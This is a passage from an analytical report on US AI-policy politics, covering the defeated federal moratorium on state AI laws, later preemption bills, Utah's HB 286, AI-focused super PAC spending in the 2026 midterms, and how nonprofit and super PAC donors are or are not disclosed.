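Some of the opposition would have existed without a coalition. Democrats had strong reasons to vote against a provision in a Trump bill, and governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers. AI-safety groups helped these opponents act together and gave them lists of laws the moratorium would affect, but no senator is known to have changed sides because of them. Their contribution was probably real but modest. Progressive groups could add little to a Democratic vote that was already almost certain, and the conservatives supplied the remaining votes needed.

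The moratorium might also have failed later in the House, where Greene had threatened to vote against the package if it returned with the provision in it. The House approved the final version by 218 votes to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Greene would have needed one other Republican to change sides with her to defeat it.

Advocates may have faced a weaker opponent than they thought. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that Trump's allies in the technology industry gave up early because they saw they would probably lose a public fight. But Davis told AP that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and Trump's commerce secretary were pressing the president to support the moratorium, which is hard to reconcile with Leicht's argument. If Leicht is right, though, the next attempt was bound to be harder to stop.

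### How preemption returned

The next attempt came in November 2025, when the White House, technology companies and some members of Congress tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress convened more than 250 organisations against it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. Bannon complained on his show that the sponsors were trying to slip preemption into a 9,000-page bill "in the dark of night", as NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reports. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

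Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggests that this defeat may have been even bigger than July's. Jones, in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*, describes an extraordinary push by the White House, which had stayed quiet at the crucial moment in the summer. The mixed coalition held against this stronger opposition. But a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which gave Democrats a veto they had lacked in July, so the conservatives may have mattered less to the result this time.

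Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these steps and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. A coalition that wins votes in Congress has little influence over measures like these, which depend on the courts.

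Preemption also returned to Congress, this time with a Democratic sponsor. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

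The coalition now had to persuade a Democrat, Representative Trahan of Massachusetts, so it relied on different advocates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes a petition there, which ARI ran with Encode, Public Citizen and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible. The coalition also worked with both parties at the state level. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, reports on a letter led by Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican who had appeared at ARI's press conference a year earlier.

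Trahan and Obernolte's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how sponsors limit a bill's scope to keep support from both parties. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws to AI and regulate the businesses that use it. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place.

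That is close to what the coalition wanted, but its campaign may not be the cause. Democrats had won the House that month, so a Democratic sponsor had to make fewer concessions to Republicans. Floor preemption also denies businesses most of what they hoped to gain, because they would still face different rules in different states. Republicans who supported the bill because they wanted a single national standard now have much less reason to vote for it.

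### Utah's HB 286 and its backers

Passing a bill can be much harder than blocking one, even with a Republican sponsor in a state that Republicans dominate, such as Utah. In January 2026 Fiefia, a first-term Republican, introduced HB 286, which would have required AI companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have required them to report problems to the state or face large fines. The White House told Utah's legislators that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

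Two AI-safety groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode, supported Fiefia. The fullest account of their work is the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The Secure AI Project hired a local official and Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as lobbyists. One of its founders and one of its analysts also registered as lobbyists. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign shortly before he introduced the bill. The two groups commissioned a poll, and Encode used the results in mass text messages that urged voters to resist "an unelected White House bureaucrat".

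Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told the Examiner that a poll found 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported HB 286. The Examiner doesn't report how many people were polled or what they were asked, and both sponsors of the poll were lobbying for the bill. Support was also much lower in national polls such as Navigator's, where 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Both results can be right, because people often approve of a specific measure when someone describes its benefits. But they may not have heard the case against it, and few would necessarily base their vote on the issue. The poll is reasonable evidence that the idea was popular in both parties, though the exact figure is unreliable.

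The Examiner complains that groups with left-leaning money were quietly stoking a dispute among Republicans. Encode has received grants from the network of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar and, in 2024, $100,000 from a foundation run by Democratic donors. The Secure AI Project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The article also quotes Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, who wrote in 2021 that scepticism is warranted when "nominal conservatives start rushing to the left" as left-wing money arrives.

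Wisor replied that his group supports legislators of both parties who want to protect the public from severe harm. Encode's co-director, Adam Billen, said that it works with anyone who shares its aims and had helped Cruz and the Trump administration pass the law against sexual deepfakes. Encode worked against Cruz on the moratorium within a few months of working with him on that law.

The funding and the staff's careers are relevant, but they don't show that anyone steered Fiefia. He had spoken against the federal moratorium at an ARI event in June 2025, months before Encode's donation. AI-safety groups therefore already knew him, but lobbyists normally find sponsors this way. The article cites no grant from Coefficient to the Secure AI Project, and some of its evidence, such as the pronouns on Encode employees' profiles, has nothing to do with the bill. The word "quietly" is only partly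 fair, since the lobbyists had registered and Encode had publicly endorsed the bill, though voters who received the texts may still have known nothing about Encode's donors.

HB 286 died in the state Senate. The White House had objected to the bill before the Examiner reported on its backers, so the dispute over money was probably not the main reason it failed. The defeat did Fiefia little political harm. He later ousted a sitting state senator and will join the chamber that stopped his bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Other Utah Republicans have moved in his direction. In September the governor, Spencer Cox, called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reported the same day that Trump had called concerns about AI a "HOAX". Cox,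 however, was asking Congress for a national framework, not for a new version of HB 286.

### Florida's bill and the objection to age checks

Humans First supported Florida's AI Bill of Rights, a bill on parental permission for companion chatbots. The bill had a more powerful sponsor, the Republican governor Ron DeSantis, and it passed the state Senate. In March 2026 the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote on it, although Humans First had sent a delegation to his office.

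Child protection is usually the easiest demand for left and right to agree on, but this bill divided them over the age checks it would probably have required. Spitfire News argues that adults would have to give identity documents to private firms, and that hackers have already stolen such data from tens of thousands of people. A government could also use a database linking people's names to their online activity to watch its critics.

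Progressives also worry about who would enforce the law. Spitfire News points out that they can help pass a bill and then have no say when officials like DeSantis enforce it. Joe Allen, then still at Humans First, dismissed the backlash against age checks. That is easy for someone who trusts Florida's government, but a progressive partner has good reason to ask for limits in the bill's text.

These objections did not decide the outcome in Florida, where Republicans have large majorities in both chambers and the speaker who blocked the bill belongs to the governor's party. In Congress, they could keep a similar bill from getting the Democratic votes it needs. One way to keep the support of both sides would be to regulate the product for everyone, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration does with its tests for chatbots before release. Companies would then not need to know which users are children.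 Conservatives who want parents to decide would get less than they asked for, and adults would face some limits too.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain relies much less on matching the messenger to the party. Its staff brief parliamentarians one at a time and ask them to support a public statement that names the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures had done so, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

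These supporters endorsed the argument about extinction that American campaigners had left out of the moratorium fight. Signing was also easier for them than voting would have been. The British government controls most of Parliament's time and can usually rely on its own members, so a hundred signatories from several parties could put pressure on ministers but could not pass a law. Together, ControlAI's supporters had less power over British AI policy than four Republican senators had over American policy on one night in July. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the party had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

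## Spending on candidates of both parties

Republicans decided the Senate's vote on the moratorium in July 2025, and both sides of the AI dispute soon began spending to influence the next congressional elections. The industry's network, Leading the Future, launched in August, and Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Each supports candidates of both parties.

### How a paired network works

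Public First Action, the non-profit led by Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, funds the network's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican one, Defending Our Values. It also funds Public First PAC, a third super PAC that mainly passes money to those two. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traces the transfers through Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. The non-profit gave $15.4 million to the Democratic committee, $7.9 million to the Republican one and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC sent a further $4 million to the Democratic side and $300,000 to the Republican side.

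The Democratic committee got more than twice as much as the Republican one. The network spent about $15 million on one Democrat in a New York primary, which probably accounts for the whole difference.

In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Stewart justifies working with both parties by saying that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". Carson promises that no official who backs AI safeguards "will stand alone". A Republican who votes for safety tests can therefore expect help from a committee with a Republican name and a Republican leader if the industry pays for attacks.

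Leading the Future is a super PAC that mostly funds two others: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each of them $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports another $10 million each in the second quarter. By the autumn each had received $20 million.

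The network treated the two parties differently despite the equal transfers. According to a July count by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million attacking Democrats and nothing attacking Republicans. Almost all the attack money seems to have gone into the same New York primary.

Both networks resemble Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic, on the safety side, with OpenAI's leaders and the investors Andreessen and Horowitz in a small group of donors that gave over $180 million to elect candidates who favour their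 policies.

### The groups that only attack

The AI Populists' committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have no Republican counterpart. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. All six of that committee's targets were Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance chooses which candidates to oppose based on who funds them. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat, all of whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Opposing the Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, also helped the left, because he faced a democratic socialist.

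### How much they spent, and when

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal candidates by 6 November 2026, according to Gage, citing Transformer's tracker. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million. In April the industry was ahead, with $8.15 million of the $11.71 million Transformer (2026) had counted.

These totals depend on which committees one counts. Transformer's tracker covers a chosen list of committees with known ties to the AI industry and updates its record of their FEC filings every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that White's tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

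Estimates of the safety side's spending vary more than those of the pro-AI side's. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports just over $29 million from pro-AI groups as of late October, but $21 million from sceptical ones. The $21 million appears to leave out spending on the New York primary.

The committees' next reports were due on 3 December. Super PACs have to report late spending on candidates within 24 hours, so these reports should change the totals only slightly. They are more likely to add donations and transfers from the campaign's last weeks.

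Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that the two paired networks spent $50.7 million there, and that by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. The behaviour of its donors fits that explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew $25 million from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a network's money also has the most effect in primaries, because turnout is low and the winner in a safe seat is almost certain to reach Congress.

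### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-authored the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) puts the total from both sides at $27 million, while Sledge, who counts only the two networks, puts it at $21.3 million.

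Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Public First, which backed Bores, had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Leading the Future's defeat of a legislator who regulated AI may frighten others, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

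### Results in November

The table shows the main general-election results, based on Gage and on White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money it lists went to primaries.

| Race | Candidate | AI-focused spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First for him, including $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Ohio 7th District | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First for him | Won |
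| Pennsylvania 7th District | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First for him | Won |
| California 11th District | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First for him | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First for him, $263,000 | Won |
| Texas 35th District | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First for him | Lost |
| Texas 9th District | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First for Mealer | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First for him, $960,000 | Lost |
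| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First for him; Leading the Future for his Democratic opponent | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future for her, $3.2 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future for him, $590,428; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future for her, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance against, $612,000 | Lost |
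| Arizona 1st District | Jay Feely (R) | Leading the Future for him; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| California 34th District | Jimmy Gomez (D) | Leading the Future for him; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted (R) | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | Tomorrow Together against; Alliance for a Better Future for him | Lost |
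| Four House seats | Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan (all R) | Tomorrow Together against | All lost |

All four Democrats in the table whom Public First backed won, including Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Four of the five Republicans it backed lost, though they had won their primaries. The network could therefore help choose Republican nominees but could not get most of them elected. Public First called the night "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results also set back Public First's own plan to build support in both parties, since it will now have many more allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

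Gage credits the populist groups with defeating all 11 of their targets. But Husted is on both groups' lists, so they targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th District, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat. The group finished with just over $20 million unspent and is already talking about 2028.

The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that grew out of opposition to the moratorium, also spent on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Gage treats the group as an ally of the industry, which is surprising given its origins. Its Kansas advertisement partly supports her reading, because it promoted AI and warned against the rules that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would write. But the group could oppose their rules and still want others,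 as it did in 2025.

### Separating the money from the wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026), seven Senate seats. Almost any group that attacked Republicans in close races that year would have a good record. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, and every Democrat except Gomez won. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety network, a result that is hard to attribute to voters' views on AI.

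The AI groups also spent little compared with other donors. Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million to Republican causes, about six times what all the AI-focused super PACs spent, and his side still lost the Texas Senate race he cared about most. In Ohio, crypto committees spent $64 million to help Husted and he lost anyway, so it would be rash to credit his defeat to two populist committees.

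Other campaigns also made the populists' argument. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and cited estimates of about $60 million in spending. One of the advertisements attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, which Guardrails Alliance was also trying to do.

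The watchdog thinks the message must work because so many campaigns would have tested it before paying for it. Their spending is fair evidence that campaign staff believed the message worked, but it does not show how many votes the advertisements changed. The project also wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Both results suggest that the issue mattered, probably more than any committee's spending on it. They are weaker evidence of voters' views on safety tests for advanced models, because data centres raise electricity bills and take up land whether or not the models they run are dangerous.

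A better test would first separate safe seats from close ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) did this for Fairshake, which had boasted of a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White classes a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side (*Election results*). The same split would help in judging Leading the Future's primary record. CNBC reported during the summer that 25 of its 28 candidates had already won, but did not show how many had been favourites.

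The next step is to compare margins instead of wins. An analyst could match the Republicans whom Guardrails Alliance attacked with Republicans in races where no AI group spent money, choosing districts with similar past results, incumbents and total spending. Suppose margins fell eight points from 2024 for the Republicans it attacked and six points for the others. The money might have caused the extra two-point drop, but Guardrails Alliance might also have been good at picking weak opponents, so even this comparison would probably overstate the effect of its spending.

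A network could get firmer evidence of whether its advertisements change votes by showing them in randomly chosen parts of a district and comparing the vote there with the rest. Primaries also help, because a swing between parties cannot decide them. Gomez's defeat has the same advantage, since he lost to someone on his left, but it is only one race, and many voters there may have wanted a change.

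### Opposite messages from the same network

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in a study for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. She found them in Google's public archive of political ads and traced the sponsors' money through FEC filings. Her linked examples come from searches covering 1 January to 23 October 2026. The archive does not cover television or post, so the study cannot show everything that voters received. The number of campaigns is also a poor guide to how many people saw each one.

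Leading the Future funds committees that back candidates of both parties. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First also backed both parties in Texas, where Defending Our Values ran advertisements for De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran them for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI. Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

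Much of this is ordinary targeting. McAdams and Gober were running in different states for different parties, so both descriptions could be true. Political Bytes (2026), a digest of news reports, points out that single-issue groups often campaign on whatever matters most to voters. An advertisement can affect AI policy without mentioning AI, because the candidate will know who paid for it.

Leading the Future's directors told Axios in the spring that they judge candidates by "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". Carson told CNBC that people "from pro-Trump to anti-Trump" recognise that companies can't release AI without any government concern. On these accounts, a candidate's opinion of Trump is irrelevant to either network, so each can consistently support candidates who disagree about him.

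That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the advertisements' silence about AI harder to defend. If the network does not care what a candidate thinks of Trump, an advertisement about Trump hides the network's reason for spending the money. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this gap between what the groups want and what they tell voters. The Alliance for Secure AI also tailored its 2025 advertisements to left and right, but both versions were openly about AI.

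The advertisement described its candidate accurately and named the committee that paid for it, so calling it deceptive seems too strong. But viewers in Utah would probably have wanted to know that money from the same source was being used to promote a "MAGA warrior" in Texas, and they could not have guessed this from the name "Think Big."

Public First comes closer to misleading people when it says it is fighting "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* notes that the group's only disclosed donor was Anthropic. A voter could reasonably take the slogan to mean that no large AI company was funding the campaign.

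Political groups can campaign openly on AI. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Voters knew what the sponsor wanted and could at least disagree with its argument.

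## What must be disclosed and what groups choose to disclose

A political advertisement in the United States has to name the committee that paid for it, but finding out who funded the committee is often much harder. How hard depends on the legal form of each group the money passed through, and the networks that campaign on AI usually combine several forms.

### What the law makes public

Charities and advocacy groups file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The public version covers income, spending, senior staff pay and grants to other organisations, but generally leaves out donors' names. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* makes exceptions for private foundations and for any names in a group's application for tax-exempt status. The second could matter for an incubated group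 that lists its parent as a donor when it applies.

The IRS knows more about charities' donors than about advocacy groups'. A 501(c)(3) charity must give it the names of large donors, normally those who gave $5,000 or more. Regulations published in May 2020 ended that duty for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups (Inside Political Law, 2020). These groups now report only how much each large donor gave, though they must keep the names and show them to the IRS if it examines them. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) still contain this rule. The agency argued that it has wide discretion to decide whether donors' names help it enforce tax law, according to *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman.

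The returns also appear late. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a group whose financial year ends in December has until 15 May to file and can get an automatic six-month extension. A group that campaigned in the November 2026 elections may therefore not have to publish that year's accounts until November 2027. If it received a gift in January 2026, the amount could stay off the public record for 22 months, and the donor's name would never appear.

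Old tax returns can still show where a group's money went. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) on the industry's side, also led the Digital First Project, which turned out to belong to another 501(c)(4), American Resolve. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that, according to its returns, American Resolve had no payroll in 2022 and received $505,000 from donors the returns did not name. It spent $266,405 that year, of which $200,405 went to Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose vice president had set up American Resolve. The next year, Targeted Victory received $344,038 of the $399,473 American Resolve spent.

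Super PACs disclose much more. They report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names of people who give more than $200 in a year. Donation reports are usually due monthly or quarterly, while large spending on candidates must be reported within a day or two. Voters may therefore see the advertisements before they can look up the latest donors. On 9 July 2026, Citation Needed listed the safety network's three super PACs as having spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million, probably because their next donation reports were not yet due.

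Super PACs must also report whom they pay, but this can reveal little if the recipient is an obscure company. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the group filed in May against American Mission and Think Big, the two partisan committees on the industry's side. The complaint alleges that they used shell companies to hide who makes their advertisements and messages. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each committee had sent over 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations. The payments totalled more than $10 million, and both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. These facts are suspicious, but a complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law.

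Lobbyists who approach Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports on their clients, the issues they worked on and the money involved. If the client is a coalition, the lobbyist generally also has to name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps direct it, so coalition partners could learn from the reports who else is doing so. These rules do not cover campaigns that ask ordinary people to contact their representatives. States have their own registers with different rules.

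Paid posts on social media are the least regulated. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose that a company paid them to endorse its product, but its rules are about commerce. Election law requires a notice on many paid advertisements about candidates. A paid post that argues for selling chips to China without mentioning a product or a candidate can fall outside both sets of rules.

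### From a donor to an advertisement

Suppose that in March 2026 a donor gives $1 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the safety side's election network. The group passes the money to its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, which spends it on advertisements for a candidate in Texas. The table shows what the public could find out about each step, assuming Public First Action's financial year ends in December.

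| Step | Where it appears | When | Whose name is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor gives to Public First Action | The group's tax return | May 2027, or November 2027 with an extension | Nobody's, only the amount |
| Public First Action gives to Defending Our Values | The super PAC's report to the FEC | Usually within months | Public First Action |
| Defending Our Values buys the advertisements | A spending report to the FEC and a notice in the advertisement | Within days, and on screen | Defending Our Values |

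Someone who sees the advertisement can trace the money back to Public First Action, but no public record names the donor who gave it to the group.

A donor who gives directly to a super PAC cannot avoid disclosure in this way. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the safety network's super PACs $500,000, and his name appeared in their reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to a July report, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

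In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had received at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. The group had sent that amount to its super PACs, and its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Six individuals, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, had given to the super PACs directly.

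Public First Action's transfers to the three super PACs have since grown much larger, to $24.3 million, according to Koltai's later figures. Anthropic's second gift came with the same condition, so other donors must have supplied this money too, and nearly all of them remain unknown.

This reasoning assumes that Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, and nothing suggests that it didn't. But although Anthropic's money did not buy the advertisements, it may have made them easier to pay for. If Anthropic pays for polling and staff that other donors would otherwise have covered, more of those donors' money is free for the super PACs.

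### Anthropic's two gifts

Reports put Anthropic's support for Public First Action at either $20 million or $40 million, and both figures were right when they appeared. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The next day Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) confirmed that this was in addition to the first gift. Gage's post-election figure of $40 million includes both gifts.

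Anthropic had therefore provided about a quarter of the money by the end of June, and at most 40% after its second gift. Citation Needed describes the network as funded "chiefly" by Anthropic, which seems too strong. Anthropic is the largest known donor, but other donors together gave more.

Secrecy about the other donors makes mistakes more likely, because critics will tend to attribute all of a network's spending to its only publicly known large donor. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, wrote that Anthropic gave the $40 million to a super PAC, and described a $10 million effort for Alex Bores as the work of "Anthropic-affiliated groups". Public First Action is not a super PAC, and it had agreed not to use Anthropic's money for candidates.

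Anthropic could also have been clearer at the start. In July it stated that both gifts came with a ban on influencing federal, state or local elections, but its February announcement did not mention this condition. On the day of that announcement, the group launched advertisements for two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, according to the CNBC report *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026). Readers could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was paying for them.

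### Reasons for keeping donors private

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Cohen, who had given openly, said using a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but that doesn't explain why it would be good for voters.

Brad Carson told CNBC that the group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, which points to a better reason for not naming donors. An OpenAI employee who funds a campaign against the company's president might well fear for their job. American law has long recognised this kind of risk. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil-rights group, to hand over its list of members, who had faced threats and lost jobs after being identified.

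This is a good argument for protecting an employee who gives a few thousand dollars. It is much weaker for someone who gives millions to help decide who sits in Congress, because that donor has far more power than the NAACP's members had and voters have more reason to know who the donor is. A group could protect smaller donors and still identify the largest by publishing only gifts above a certain size.

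Transformer called Public First Action's secrecy about its donors ironic, because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. It conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, since openness about AI models helps the public judge how dangerous they are, while openness about donations helps prevent corruption. A group can consistently want the first without the second, but Public First Action also accuses its opponents of hiding their aims, and that criticism is less convincing from a group that hides its donors.

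Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, disclosed more about its election money because its donors gave to it directly. However, Transformer found that Perplexity, an AI company barred from spending on federal elections because it is a government contractor, had given $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave personally, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, whose other donors are secret.

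Transformer itself has ties to the safety side. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving. When Transformer asked Leamer about American Resolve, he replied that the publication and its staff had been funded by, or had worked for, organisations on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed his statement and linked to a full list of its donors and those of its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Leamer did not provide a donor list for any of his three groups. Transformer's funding is a reason to check its work on the industry for bias, but it can't explain why Transformer published an article criticising the safety side's own network.

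### Gift policies, donor lists and statements of origin

Some groups publish much more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute publishes audited accounts and names its largest donor. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund list many of their grants online, so a coalition partner can look up a charity there without waiting for its tax return. However, a funder may leave grants off its list, and these lists do not normally cover the personal political donations of the wealthy people behind the funder.

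Humans in Control, the volunteer group preparing for the 2028 presidential primaries, has a gift policy that allows donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. It announced this rule in its appeal for donors and linked to the full policy. It also disclosed who founded it and how it divides its work between a charity and an advocacy arm.

The policy's rule about job titles leaves a gap, because an early employee of an AI company can own shares worth many millions and so may have more to gain from a favourable law than an executive who joined last year. A limit on how much each employee may give would deal with this better. Outsiders also cannot check whether a group follows its policy unless it names its large donors.

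For an incubated group, the most useful document may be a short statement of its origins, listing the parent organisation, the staff who set the group up, the size and terms of any loan, and the date a separate board took over. Humans First, which grew out of the Center for AI Safety, could have answered most of its critics' questions on a single page of its website. Such a statement takes little effort to write, but it may drive away some supporters. A group that expects to lose many supporters this way has more reason to publish the statement before they join.

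### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

AI companies also build coalitions, and the same standard should apply to them. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). This proposed California ballot measure merged two rival proposals and would have required companies to check users' ages. OpenAI's support was therefore public from the beginning.

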